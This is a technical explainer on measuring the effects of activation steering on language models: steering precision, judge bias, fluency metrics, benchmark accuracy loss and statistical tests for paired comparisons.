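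In this invented example, the coordinates are values, each scored from 0 to 1. An unsteered answer scores 0.4 for security and 0.6 for benevolence, and the operator wants to raise security to 0.8 without changing benevolence. The steered answer scores 0.7 for security and 0.3 for benevolence. Security falls 0.1 short of the requested increase of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25. Benevolence drops by 0.3 and the total movement is about 0.42, so orthogonality is about 0.71. A test of security alone would show that steering achieved three-quarters of the requested increase, but would miss the drop in benevolence.

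Chang and colleagues applied this to text rewriting, not to values. They measured reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length across 2,048 tasks, which paired each of 64 texts with 32 targets. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, which means that a typical rewrite moved the text about as far off the requested direction as along it.

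Larger models controlled the amount of change better, but they still changed attributes they weren't asked to change about as much. More detailed prompts had a similar effect. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best one reduced both kinds of error, but doubling the number of rewrites lowered the median steering error by at most 0.031. In a simpler test with only reading difficulty and formality, Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the steering error as a penalty. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but orthogonality, which measures the unrequested changes, stayed about the same (0.147 before and 0.160 after).

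A low orthogonality score can be misleading on its own. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model copied the original text in 13.2% of the tasks, which avoided side effects only because the text didn't change. A tester therefore needs to consider this score together with how far the output moved toward the target.

Applying the method to values is harder. Chang and colleagues could score their attributes with fixed rules such as word counts, but scoring values takes a judge model, which makes random errors. Errors in its scores for the values not being steered would look like sideways movement. Scoring two sets of unsteered answers to the same questions would show how much of the movement is noise. Steering should also cause some real sideways movement, because neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tend to rise together.

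### Averages that hide failures

An average can improve even when steering has no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on many questions. Suppose the control success rate rises from 40% to 80% on 100 questions. Steering may have turned 40 failures into successes and caused no new failures, or it may have turned 55 failures into successes and 15 successes into failures. An operator would want to know about those 15, especially if they have something in common.

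Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that CAA often has the opposite of its intended effect. They used 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about a model's personality and attitudes, and steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they fitted a straight line to the logit difference m against steering strength. In several datasets, the line sloped down for almost half the questions, which means that steering made the favoured answer less likely.

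Part of the unevenness came from the answer labels, not the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had balanced their training examples so that the favoured answer was equally often A or B, and equally often Yes or No. Steering still often worked better when the favoured answer had a particular letter, or when it was "Yes". A test in which "Yes" always favours the value could therefore overstate how well steering controls the model. Testers should include questions where "Yes" favours the value and questions where "No" does, and report the two sets of results separately.

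Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested seven ways of writing the training prompts for CAA on 36 datasets of the same kind. Every version had a positive effect on average, but steering moved the logit difference the wrong way for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. No version was clearly better than the others, so rewording the training examples seems unlikely to fix the problem.

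The training activations partly predicted which datasets would be unreliable. Steering worked better when the activation differences that CAA averages pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate groups along the steering vector. An operator could check both before generating any steered text. Braun argues in the thesis that steering fails when a single direction is too simple to represent the behaviour.

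The one-third figure counts every shift in the wrong direction, including shifts too small to change the model's answer, and it comes from a single model that Meta released in 2023. Neither Tan and colleagues' main measure nor Braun and colleagues' tests involved free text. Kim and colleagues' study suggests that newer models also respond unevenly, at least from one value to another. A control result should therefore include the number of answers gained and lost for each value.

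### Checking the judge

Most of these scores depend on a judge model or a classifier, whose mistakes can change the measured gain. Suppose a judge says yes to a share s of the answers that really favour the value, and to a share f of those that don't. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate is:

measured rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

The measured gain is therefore (s − f) times the true gain. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, a real rise from 40% to 80% would be measured as a rise from 44% to 68%. Mistakes of this kind make steering look weaker than it is. It is more dangerous if the judge makes different mistakes on steered answers, for example because it answers yes whenever the word "security" appears, since this could produce a measured gain where there is none.

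The basic check is to have people label a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include steered and unsteered answers for every value, so that the tester can compare the judge's mistakes in each group. Kim and colleagues collected 2,000 ratings and 1,500 comparisons and rankings from 25 people. Their ranking-based scores differed from the human ratings by 1.4 points on average, while scores from language models that rated texts directly differed by 2.1 to 4.2 points. People agreed with 85.3% of the pairwise rankings, and most disagreements involved texts with similar scores.

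Simple agreement can look better than it is when one answer is much more common. If a judge and a human rater each say yes to 90% of answers, they will agree 82% of the time by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Jin and colleagues report 94% agreement for control as a simple percentage, without correcting for chance.

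A second judge from a different developer can reveal preferences that come from the first judge's training. Kim and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B as their judge, but it was also one of the ten models they tested and was among the easiest to steer. They tried other judges and found only modest differences, but that comparison appears to cover only unsteered answers. Scoring the steered answers with a second judge would show whether Gemma still ranks among the easiest to steer when another model is the judge.

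The order of two answers can affect which one a judge prefers. If the order is random, an unbiased judge should pick the first answer about half the time. Kim and colleagues chose Gemma 3 27B as their judge because it came closest to half, while several other models they considered were far from it. Random order stops position bias from favouring the steered answers, but a judge that often picks the first answer regardless of content will still hide real differences. Showing the judge each pair in both orders, and counting a tie when its verdict changes, reveals how often order decides the verdict.

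## Measuring fluency

Steering can raise the control success rate and still produce broken or repetitive sentences, so fluency has to be measured separately. Researchers use perplexity, counts of repeated words, judge models and human readers. Each method misses some kind of damage, and perplexity and word counts can rate a broken text as better than a good one.

### Perplexity

The perplexity formula in the first section has a simpler equivalent. Multiply the probabilities p₁ to p_T that a scoring model gives to the T tokens of a text, then take the inverse of the T-th root:

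perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T)^(−1/T)

Suppose the four tokens of a short sentence have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001, so the perplexity is 10. If the last token were a word with a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 5.6. In a 100-token text, the same substitution would lower perplexity by only about 2%, so one unusual word raises perplexity far more in a short answer than in a long one.

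The model that scores fluency should be different from both the steered model and its unsteered version. A steered model gives high probabilities to its own sentences because the steering that shaped them also shapes its predictions. The unsteered version is biased toward the baseline answers because it wrote them.

Low perplexity doesn't necessarily mean good prose. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used GPT-2 to score personal narratives. The human originals had an average perplexity of 22.8, and GPT-5.4's rewrites averaged 17.7. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), human text had a GPT-2 perplexity of 23.69, while Mistral 7B's output had 9.03. A drop in perplexity after steering may only mean that the prose has become more formulaic.

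Repetition lowers perplexity much further. Suppose a model writes an eight-token sentence and the scoring model gives each token a probability of 0.1, so the perplexity is 10. If the model then repeats the sentence nine more times and the scoring model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.95, the perplexity of the whole text falls to 1.3.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from an experiment that steered models toward topics such as carrots. The experiment used a separate scoring model, OLMo 2 13B.

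| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| A loop of "carrots are carrot" | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about the carrot's root and vitamins | 5.15 |
| A sentence about the population of London | 14.41 |
| The ornate opening of a story about a rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The loop has the best score and a grammatical question has the worst. Across 48 combinations of model and method, Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0 between perplexity and a judge model's fluency ratings. They calculated the correlation from averages for each model and method, so it is also evidence against using perplexity to compare models, a use they suggest may still be suitable.

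### Perplexity at different steering strengths

Perplexity can fall under a slight push and then rise steeply under a strong one. Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, steered the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama toward the style of *Don Quixote*. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. Ahmed counted how often each token occurs in the book, both overall and after the one or two tokens before it, and used these counts to change the model's logits:

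z′ = z + λ · Σ wₙ · log Pₙ(token | tokens before it)

Here z is the original logit, Pₙ is the probability from n-grams of length n, wₙ is a fixed weight that favours longer n-grams, and λ is the steering strength. This method changes the model's logits, not its activations, but measuring the damage poses the same problem.

Ahmed had the model continue 20 prompts at 14 steering strengths (λ) and used the unsteered model to measure the perplexity of the resulting texts. Perplexity was 43.4 without steering and 21.1 at λ = 0.1, but it exceeded 1,500 at λ = 0.8 and reached 2,400 to 2,600 at the two highest strengths. Someone who compared only λ = 0.1 with no steering would conclude that steering improves fluency.

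The sample texts give reasons to doubt Ahmed's interpretation of the drop in perplexity as an improvement. At λ = 0.4, the sample text kept returning to the rain on the narrator's skin and the waves on the shore, yet its perplexity was 1.4, lower than the 1.9 of a coherent unsteered story from the same prompt. Even at λ = 1.0, the sample text scored only 2.9, so a few extreme texts probably dominate the averages. If the figures are plain averages over the 20 prompts, a single text whose perplexity fell by 446 would explain the whole drop from 43.4 to 21.1.

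The median is less sensitive to such outliers. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) used it to measure how steering against toxicity affects answers to harmless prompts. Their method, which steers several layers at once, raised the median perplexity of Google's Gemma 2 2B from 27.5 to 30.4. Two versions of CAA raised it to 41.8 and 46.0.

In their main comparison, Saadatinia and colleagues divide steered by unsteered perplexity and accept only ratios between 0.01 and 1.5. The upper limit is meant to exclude incoherent text, and the lower one repetitive text. They set these limits using a judge model's ratings, then adjusted them after reading the outputs. The lower limit still looks very permissive, since one accepted result for their method had a ratio of 0.12.

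### Repeated words and phrases

Counting repeated words and phrases detects repetitive text that perplexity misses. *RangeSWA* (2026) measures how many of a text's four-word sequences repeat. A simpler measure, the type-token ratio, divides the number of different words by the total number of words.

Macocco and colleagues steered one model toward carrots, and it wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Two copies of that sentence contain 20 words but only 6 different ones, so the type-token ratio is 0.30. They also contain 17 four-word sequences, 8 of which repeat an earlier one, so the repetition rate is 47%.

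The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, even in good prose, because words such as "the" keep recurring, so testers should compare texts of similar length. Counting repeated four-word sequences misses repetition in very short texts. Under the rule in *RangeSWA*, "safe safe safe" has no repetition because it has fewer than four words.

Among the easily computed measures, the type-token ratio best predicted fluency in the carrot experiment, with a rank correlation of 0.81 with the judge's ratings. It may have done well partly because the judge's instructions listed repetition as a reason for the lowest rating, and repeating the target word was a common failure in that experiment. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough for steering methods that do subtler damage.

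Some testers combine repetition and perplexity. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) defines a score that rewards varied word pairs and low perplexity:

fluency-diversity rate = (different word pairs / all word pairs)² / ln(perplexity)

If all eight words are different, the invented eight-token sentence above scores 0.43 when the model writes it once and 0.04 when the model writes it ten times. Perplexity alone would rank the two texts in the opposite order.

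Repetition counts cannot detect scrambled grammar, because "bakery the calm lock never job" repeats nothing. They may also rise only after other damage has appeared. When *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) tested steering vectors on summaries, strong steering made models invent facts that suited the target, and stronger steering made them repeat words associated with it. No fluency measure would have caught the invented facts, because a summary containing them can be perfectly fluent.

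### Judge ratings of grammar and naturalness

A judge model can detect awkward phrasing that word counts miss. Macocco and colleagues had OLMo 2 32B rate each text on a three-point scale:

- 0: not fluent, for example incomprehensible or repetitive
- 1: somewhat fluent, with noticeable errors or awkward phrasing
- 2: fluent and almost perfect

Asking the judge for its rating before its explanation improved agreement with human raters and cut the judge's output from about 150 tokens to 10.

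The instructions need to tell the judge what to ignore. The rubric in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) excludes unfinished endings, because a token limit can cut an answer off mid-sentence. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), the judge compares the fluency of two texts, ignoring relevance, factual accuracy and style, and declares a tie if their problems are comparable.

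Judges don't always follow such instructions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that they often conflate fluency with relevance. If they do, steering that pushes answers off topic will lower the fluency scores even when the grammar is intact.

Judges are also less reliable in the middle of the scale. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on 100 generated texts. The judge and the raters agreed on sentiment for 99% of the texts and on topic for 97%, but on fluency, rated from 1 to 5, for only 73%. Agreement was 55% for texts with the middle fluency score. A judge like this can separate collapsed text from good text, but it is less reliable for detecting the slight loss of naturalness that matters to an operator who steers gently.

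A small classifier is an alternative that needs less computation. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a collection of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, and counts a text as fluent if it scores at least 0.95 out of 1. Because the training examples are single sentences, the classifier may not give a low score to a text that repeats one correct sentence ten times.

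### Relevance needs its own score

A judge that rates only fluency will pass a fluent answer even if it is off-topic, as will ConVA's grammar check. Testers therefore also need a relevance rating from a judge given both the question and the answer.

Relevance is hard to judge. Macocco and colleagues compared their judge with human raters and found 176 texts that the judge considered clearly related to the prompt but people considered only weakly related. Most of these texts only elaborated on the prompt. For example, a model told to "Explain a belief" defined the word "belief" instead of explaining one.

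They also tried an automatic measure that converts the prompt and answer into vectors and compares their directions. Its rank correlation with the judge's relevance ratings was 0.83, but it also gives high scores to answers that restate the prompt. For example, a steered model could score well on both measures by telling the would-be baker from the earlier example that leaving a permanent job to open a bakery is a big decision about work and baking, without giving any advice.

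### Human ratings

Human ratings are the standard for checking the other measures, though people also disagree about fluency. Macocco and colleagues rated about 1,200 texts themselves without knowing which model or method had produced them. Their fluency ratings matched the judge's exactly on 1,004 of the 1,188 texts compared and differed by two points on 15. Their agreement with the judge, measured by a weighted kappa that gives larger disagreements more weight, was 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for relevance. On 30 texts that all the raters scored, the average kappa between raters was 0.82 across the different measures.

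Other studies also found that people and LLM judges broadly agree. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, had 23 people rate 296 texts, and their ratings ranked the steering methods in the same order as the judge's did. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), five of the researchers each compared 200 pairs of texts for fluency and emotional expression. They broadly agreed with GPT-4o but saw smaller differences between the methods, so a judge may rank two methods correctly while overstating the gap between them.

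People who read only a small sample of answers can miss rare failures. If steering makes 1% of answers collapse into loops, a random sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none. Software can count repetition in thousands of answers, and people can then read the suspicious ones along with a random sample. People who read answers one at a time may also miss repetition across answers, such as every answer ending with the same advice about smoke alarms.

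### High fluency can mean that steering failed

The carrot experiment was part of a broader comparison of fluency with steering success. Macocco and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B and three sizes of Qwen3 (0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters). They used a base version of each model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to respond to requests.

They steered the models toward 60 topics, including carrots, doctors and golf. For each topic, model and method, they generated 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens from generic prompts such as "Tell a story". They compared five methods:

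- a prompt that makes the topic the model's specialty
- fine-tuning with LoRA on 400 sentences about the topic
- CAA
- ITI (inference-time intervention), which adds a vector from a linear classifier
- Linear AcT, which rescales and shifts activations to resemble those from texts about the topic

In the base models, the three activation methods could steer text toward the topic, but only with a large loss of fluency and relevance. Much of that loss came from repetition. CAA had the best balance of the three, but prompting and fine-tuning did better on both topic and fluency. All three activation methods, however, reduced toxic language more than prompting or fine-tuning did.

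The instruction-tuned models' texts stayed almost perfectly fluent under activation steering, with average ratings close to the maximum of 2. The ratings were high because steering changed the texts so little. Most were indistinguishable from unsteered texts, and overall they were barely more about the target topic.

Any steering method can score well on fluency by leaving the model's output unchanged, so a tester who ranks methods by fluency alone will favour ineffective ones.

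Average scores can also hide a partial failure. Suppose steering makes 30% of answers express the target value but lowers their fluency from 2 to 1, while the other 70% stay at 2. The average fluency is still 1.7. Scoring the answers that express the target value separately would show the drop to 1.

Instruction-tuned models don't always resist steering. Xenos and colleagues used CAA to steer the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B toward basic emotions, raising its average score for emotional expression from 19.7 to 61.9 out of 100. They counted only settings that kept both fluency and relevance above 85%. They added the vector at one layer and tuned its strength for each emotion, while Macocco and colleagues applied CAA at every layer. The resistance may depend on the settings and the target. Neither study steered toward Schwartz's values.

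### Judges that confuse bad conduct with bad grammar

Some judge models may give a text a lower fluency rating because of what it recommends. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether models can rate grammar independently of morality. Its 17 test sentences described actions ranging from very immoral, such as selling fake cancer medicine, to very moral, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. Each sentence had four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors.

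An average of 41 people rated each sentence for morality, and a separate group rated its grammar. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. The models also rated each sentence's grammar, and the table compares their ratings with the human ones.

| Model | Correlation with human grammar ratings | Correlation with human moral ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.43 |
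| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 |

Some language models rate the grammar of a correct sentence lower when its content is immoral. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77 and one about paying for clean water projects at 9.29. Cho and colleagues found the same tendency in several other open models, but not in the closed models they tested. Qwen3 32B, also an open model, was almost unaffected. Size doesn't explain the tendency, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had it too.

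One possible explanation for the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's moral and grammar ratings is that immoral and ungrammatical sentences are both unusual. To test this, Cho and colleagues selected sentences with matching perplexity across the levels of grammar, but the ratings still had a correlation of 0.40. When they reversed the activations along the model's morality direction in its middle layers, its grammar ratings moved closer to human ratings. This suggests that moral content was interfering with the model's grammar judgement.

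The study didn't test steered models, but its results suggest that an affected judge could mistake a change in values for a change in fluency. For example, if steering toward power makes a model recommend taking credit for a colleague's work, the judge might lower its fluency rating even though the grammar is as good as before. Steering toward benevolence could raise the rating and hide real damage. Xenos and colleagues used Qwen2.5 32B as their main judge. It would be worth checking that model for the problem, since the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions both showed it.

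### Testing a judge with grammar-matched texts

An operator can check for this bias by giving the judge texts that express opposite values in equally good language:

1. Write pairs of texts about the same situation, with the same sentence structure and length. One text favours the target value and the other opposes it. The matched texts that Jin and colleagues used to build ConVA's vectors are a possible starting point.
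2. Make extra versions of each pair with the same grammatical errors in both texts.
3. Have people confirm that the two texts in each pair are equally fluent.
4. Have the judge rate every text separately, using the same instructions as in the main test.

The error-free pairs show whether the judge scores text on one side of the value higher. The versions with errors show whether it can still detect bad grammar, since a judge that gives every text a 2 would also appear unbiased.

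Suppose the judge gives error-free texts an average fluency rating of 1.95 when they favour benevolence and 1.80 when they oppose it, a bias of 0.15 points. If steering raises the share of answers that favour benevolence from 40% to 80%, and all other answers oppose it, the bias alone will raise the average rating by 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. A measured drop of 0.05 would then correspond to a real drop of about 0.11.

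This correction assumes that the bias is the same in real answers as in the test pairs, so switching to a judge without the bias is safer. The operator should repeat the check for each value, because a judge that gives selfish answers lower grammar scores may not do the same for answers that favor novelty.

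## Measuring general performance on benchmarks

A steered model can give an answer that is fluent, on topic and wrong. "Seven times eight is fifty-four" is good English and addresses the question, so fluency and relevance scores would not reveal the mistake. To detect lost ability, testers give the steered model tasks with known answers and compare its accuracy with the unsteered model's.

### Running the comparison

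1. Choose tasks that have nothing to do with the value, such as algebra for a model steered toward security. Add some that come close to it, such as questions about insurance.
2. Choose the steering strength and other settings on one set of questions, and keep a separate set for the test.
3. Leave steering on exactly as in real use, with the same layers, token positions, gate and decoding settings.
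4. Run the unsteered model on the same questions.
5. Record which questions each model gets right, and report the difference in accuracy with its uncertainty.

Tasks related to the target value matter most when the method has a gate like ConVA's, which mostly leaves the model unsteered on unrelated questions. These tasks should still have factual answers, such as what inflation does to a bank deposit, because a change in the steered model's advice about a risky job may be the intended effect rather than damage.

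A separate test set is useful because a steering strength can look harmless by chance on the questions used to choose it. For a vector meant to improve mathematics, *RealControlBench* (2026) uses 160 problems to build the vector, 60 to choose the settings and 280 to test them, then adds problems from two competitions without retuning.

Reusing the same questions removes another source of error. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) draws 2,000 MMLU questions once and uses them for every model and steering strength. If each test used a new draw, a score could rise just because the questions were easier.

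### What each benchmark detects

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) tests steered models on MMLU, GSM8K, IFEval and TriviaQA. Yang and colleagues test mathematical ability with MATH.

| Benchmark | Task | Damage it can detect | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Lost knowledge | Errors that build up over a long answer |
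| TriviaQA | Factual questions without answer options | Facts the model no longer recalls | Faulty reasoning |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems with several steps | Slips in a written solution | Lost knowledge outside mathematics |
| MATH | Harder mathematics problems | Slips in longer solutions | Lost knowledge outside mathematics |
| IFEval | Requests with rules a program can check, such as a minimum length | Ignored instructions | False or useless content |

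A benchmark can detect a loss of ability only if the unsteered model scores above chance. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering typically changed MMLU and TriviaQA accuracy by less than 5%, and concludes that the models kept their general abilities. But one of the six models scored 22.0% on MMLU without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing, so its MMLU score could hardly have fallen further even if steering had harmed its abilities.

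### Damage that builds up over a long answer

Testers often score MMLU from a single token, taking whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's answer. A method that steers only the tokens after the prompt therefore affects far fewer positions in this test than in real use.

Suppose steering gives every token a 0.1% chance of being a serious slip. A one-letter answer would go wrong about once in 1,000 questions, while a 200-token solution would contain at least one slip 18% of the time (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). Models can notice and correct some slips, so the real gap may be smaller, but a one-letter test doesn't measure how often they make or correct slips in longer answers.

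Multiple-choice benchmarks can miss failures that appear only in long answers. Raj had four models answer 72 open-ended prompts with steering toward a behaviour, with steering away from it, and without steering. In 12 of the 288 sets of three answers, a steered answer had not finished after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 8B, steered at strengths that had stayed within a 3-point loss limit on three multiple-choice benchmarks.

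Asking the model to write out its reasoning before it chooses an option makes MMLU more sensitive to this kind of damage.

### Auto Steer on 171 questions

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi et al., 2026) used MMLU in this way to test Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user gives Auto Steer a request in plain words, such as "be funny", and the tool generates texts that fit the request and texts that don't. It then uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, to find the features that distinguish the two groups. Finally, it sets new levels for those features in the model being steered.

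The researchers wrote 14 requests, most of them for behaviours rather than values. Ten were for harmless styles, such as funny, concise or technical. The other four were relevant to safety: persuasive, emotional, authoritative and misleading. Of the 14, the harmless style "empathetic and supportive" comes closest to one of Schwartz's values, benevolence.

The test used 171 MMLU questions, three drawn at random from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered every question for each request under four conditions: no steering, the request in the prompt, Auto Steer, and both together. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it fitted the request.

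| Model and condition | Accuracy | Coherence | Fit to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, unsteered | 64.1% | 4.57 | 2.78 |
| 8B, prompting | 66.2% | 4.63 | 2.98 |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.24 | 3.34 |
| 8B, both | 52.9% | 2.52 | 3.86 |
| 70B, unsteered | 85.5% | 4.95 | 3.09 |
| 70B, prompting | 86.9% | 4.95 | 3.11 |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 73.4% | 3.89 | 3.57 |
| 70B, both | 79.0% | 4.41 | 3.33 |

Auto Steer lowered the 8B model's accuracy by 17.8 percentage points and the 70B model's by 12.1. The drops in the abstract are larger, from 66% to 46% for the 8B model and from 87% to 73% for the 70B model, because they are measured against prompting rather than the unsteered model.

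Accuracy on individual requests often differed widely from the average. With Auto Steer set to "concise" or "diplomatic", the 8B model answered 60.8% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy was 33.3% for "emotional", 32.2% for "humorous" and 24.7% for "educational", which is no better than guessing. The 70B model did worst on "motivational", at 36.3%. The damage was mild for styles that already suit exam questions, since steering had little to change.

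Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting has the best overall balance. But on the 70B model, prompting raised the fit to the request by only 0.02 points, so it may have done no harm because it barely changed the model's behaviour. A fairer comparison would match the methods on how much they change behaviour.

They also argue that the damage comes from how Auto Steer changes activations, not from the requested behaviours. The 8B results support this. Adding the request to the prompt made the answers fit the request better than Auto Steer alone did, and accuracy was 6.6 points higher. If the behaviour itself caused the errors, more of it should have lowered accuracy.

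Part of the loss may come from formatting errors. The researchers told the model to mark its final answer with a tag and counted an answer without a valid tag as wrong. They found that missing tags mostly occurred in incoherent text, so many of those answers were probably useless anyway. But a tester should report the share of missing tags separately, because a model that omits the tag needs a different fix from one that can no longer answer astronomy questions.

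Coherence and accuracy tended to fall together, but the correlation across individual answers was only 0.30 on the 8B model and 0.31 on the 70B. Answers with a coherence near 1 were right 30% to 35% of the time, and those with a coherence of 5 were right 70% to 90%. A hard question can lower both scores without any steering, so the correlation doesn't show that incoherence caused the errors. It is also too weak to use coherence as a measure of accuracy.

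The study tested one tool at one steering strength, the vendor's default. A weaker setting might have done much less damage. The default may also have been relatively stronger for the 8B model, so the results don't show that larger models are more robust. Nobody checked GPT-4o-mini's ratings against human ratings, but this doesn't affect the accuracy figures.

### Which tokens to steer

The same vectors can leave a model's MMLU score intact or sharply lower it, depending on where the tester adds them. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered models to rely on a passage in the prompt when it contradicts what the models learned in training. They compared an existing method, SPARE, which changes many sparse-autoencoder features, with their own, KPI, which changes about ten.

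In use, both methods steer only the last token of the prompt. The researchers measured side effects with a standard test program that steers every token by default, so they changed it to steer only that last token. They then ran MMLU with each kind of steering. The table shows accuracy with vectors built from one of their two datasets.

| Model | Unsteered | SPARE, last prompt token | SPARE, all tokens | KPI, last prompt token | KPI, all tokens |
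|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4% | 64.3% | 30.1% | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.6% | 68.9% | 23.0% | 69.6% | 67.1% |

When SPARE was applied to every token, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, and the models wrote fragments of web addresses. KPI did much less damage, though with vectors from the other dataset it still lowered Gemma 2's score by more than 9 points. Zhang and colleagues had tuned the strengths for a single token, and weaker steering on all tokens might have been harmless. Still, the comparison shows that a default setting in the test software can determine whether a method looks safe.

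Conversely, an operator who steers every token of a long answer but tests MMLU with steering on only one token will underestimate the damage.

Steering even a single token lowered accuracy on GSM8K. SPARE reduced it by 3.2 to 9.6 points with the vectors in the table, and KPI reduced it by 1.6 to 3.1. MMLU scores barely changed, so testing on MMLU alone would have missed the drop. One likely reason for the drop on GSM8K is that every token in a written solution can draw on the altered activations at the end of the prompt.

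### How certain is a difference?

A model that answers 66% of 171 questions correctly has a 95% margin of error of:

1.96 · √(0.66 · 0.34 / 171) = 0.071

The margin of error for a single score is about 7 points either way. Suppose steering lowers the accuracy from 66% to 59%. If the tester treats the two scores as separate samples, the margin for the difference is about 10 points, so the 7-point drop could be due to chance.

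As with control success rates, counting the answers that switched gives a more precise comparison. Suppose 20 went from right to wrong ("lost") and 8 from wrong to right ("gained"), out of n = 171:

change = (gained − lost) / n = (8 − 20) / 171 = −7.0 points

margin = 1.96 · √(gained + lost − (gained − lost)² / n) / n = 6.0 points

Matching the same scores question by question gives a 95% interval from −13.0 to −1.0. This interval excludes zero, so the drop is probably real.

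This is why a paper should report the switched answers or a paired interval. On Llama 3.1 8B, KPI lowered GSM8K accuracy from 40.9% to 37.8%. Zhang and colleagues report margins of about 1.3 points, which match one standard error rather than a 95% margin. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the difference is 3.1 points with a 95% margin of about 3.7. A paired comparison might have settled whether KPI harmed accuracy.

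Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't enlarge the sample of questions. Sprejer and colleagues collected 2,394 answers per condition, but from only 171 questions. Researchers can account for this by averaging each question's results first and then calculating the uncertainty across questions, as Vitenko (2026) did in *VERS*, a study that steers reasoning models to check their work less often. The losses from Auto Steer are large enough to stand out even if each question counts only once.

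If decoding involves random choices, a second unsteered run shows how many answers switch without any steering.

### "No significant drop" and the largest acceptable loss

Suppose only 12 answers change from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. The change in score is −2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −7.5 to +2.8. The drop isn't statistically significant, but the true loss could be 7 points. A test with so few questions can easily miss damage that matters to users.

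Panickssery and colleagues reported no significant change on MMLU, while Braun describes the same finding as a loss of a couple of percentage points. Both accounts can be right, because a loss can be too small to be significant.

To show that steering is safe enough, a tester has to decide before the test how large a drop in benchmark score would be acceptable. In this kind of test, called a non-inferiority test, the method passes if the 95% confidence interval for the change in score rules out a larger drop. The invented results below use a limit of 3 points.

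| Questions | Change in accuracy | 95% interval | Significant drop? | Loss under 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 171 | −2.3 | −7.5 to +2.8 | No | Unclear |
| 171 | −7.0 | −13.0 to −1.0 | Yes | Unclear |
| 2,000 | −1.0 | −1.9 to −0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 | −6.0 | −7.6 to −4.4 | Yes | No |

With 2,000 questions, a drop of one point is significant and still acceptable. With 171, neither result settles the matter.

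The tester can estimate how many questions are enough. Let q be the share of answers that switch in either direction and δ the acceptable loss. If steering does no real harm, a method has an 80% chance of passing with about:

n = 7.85 · q / δ²

For q = 0.16, as in the example with 28 switched answers, a limit of 3 points requires about 1,400 questions. A limit of 1 point requires about 12,600, close to the size of the whole MMLU test.

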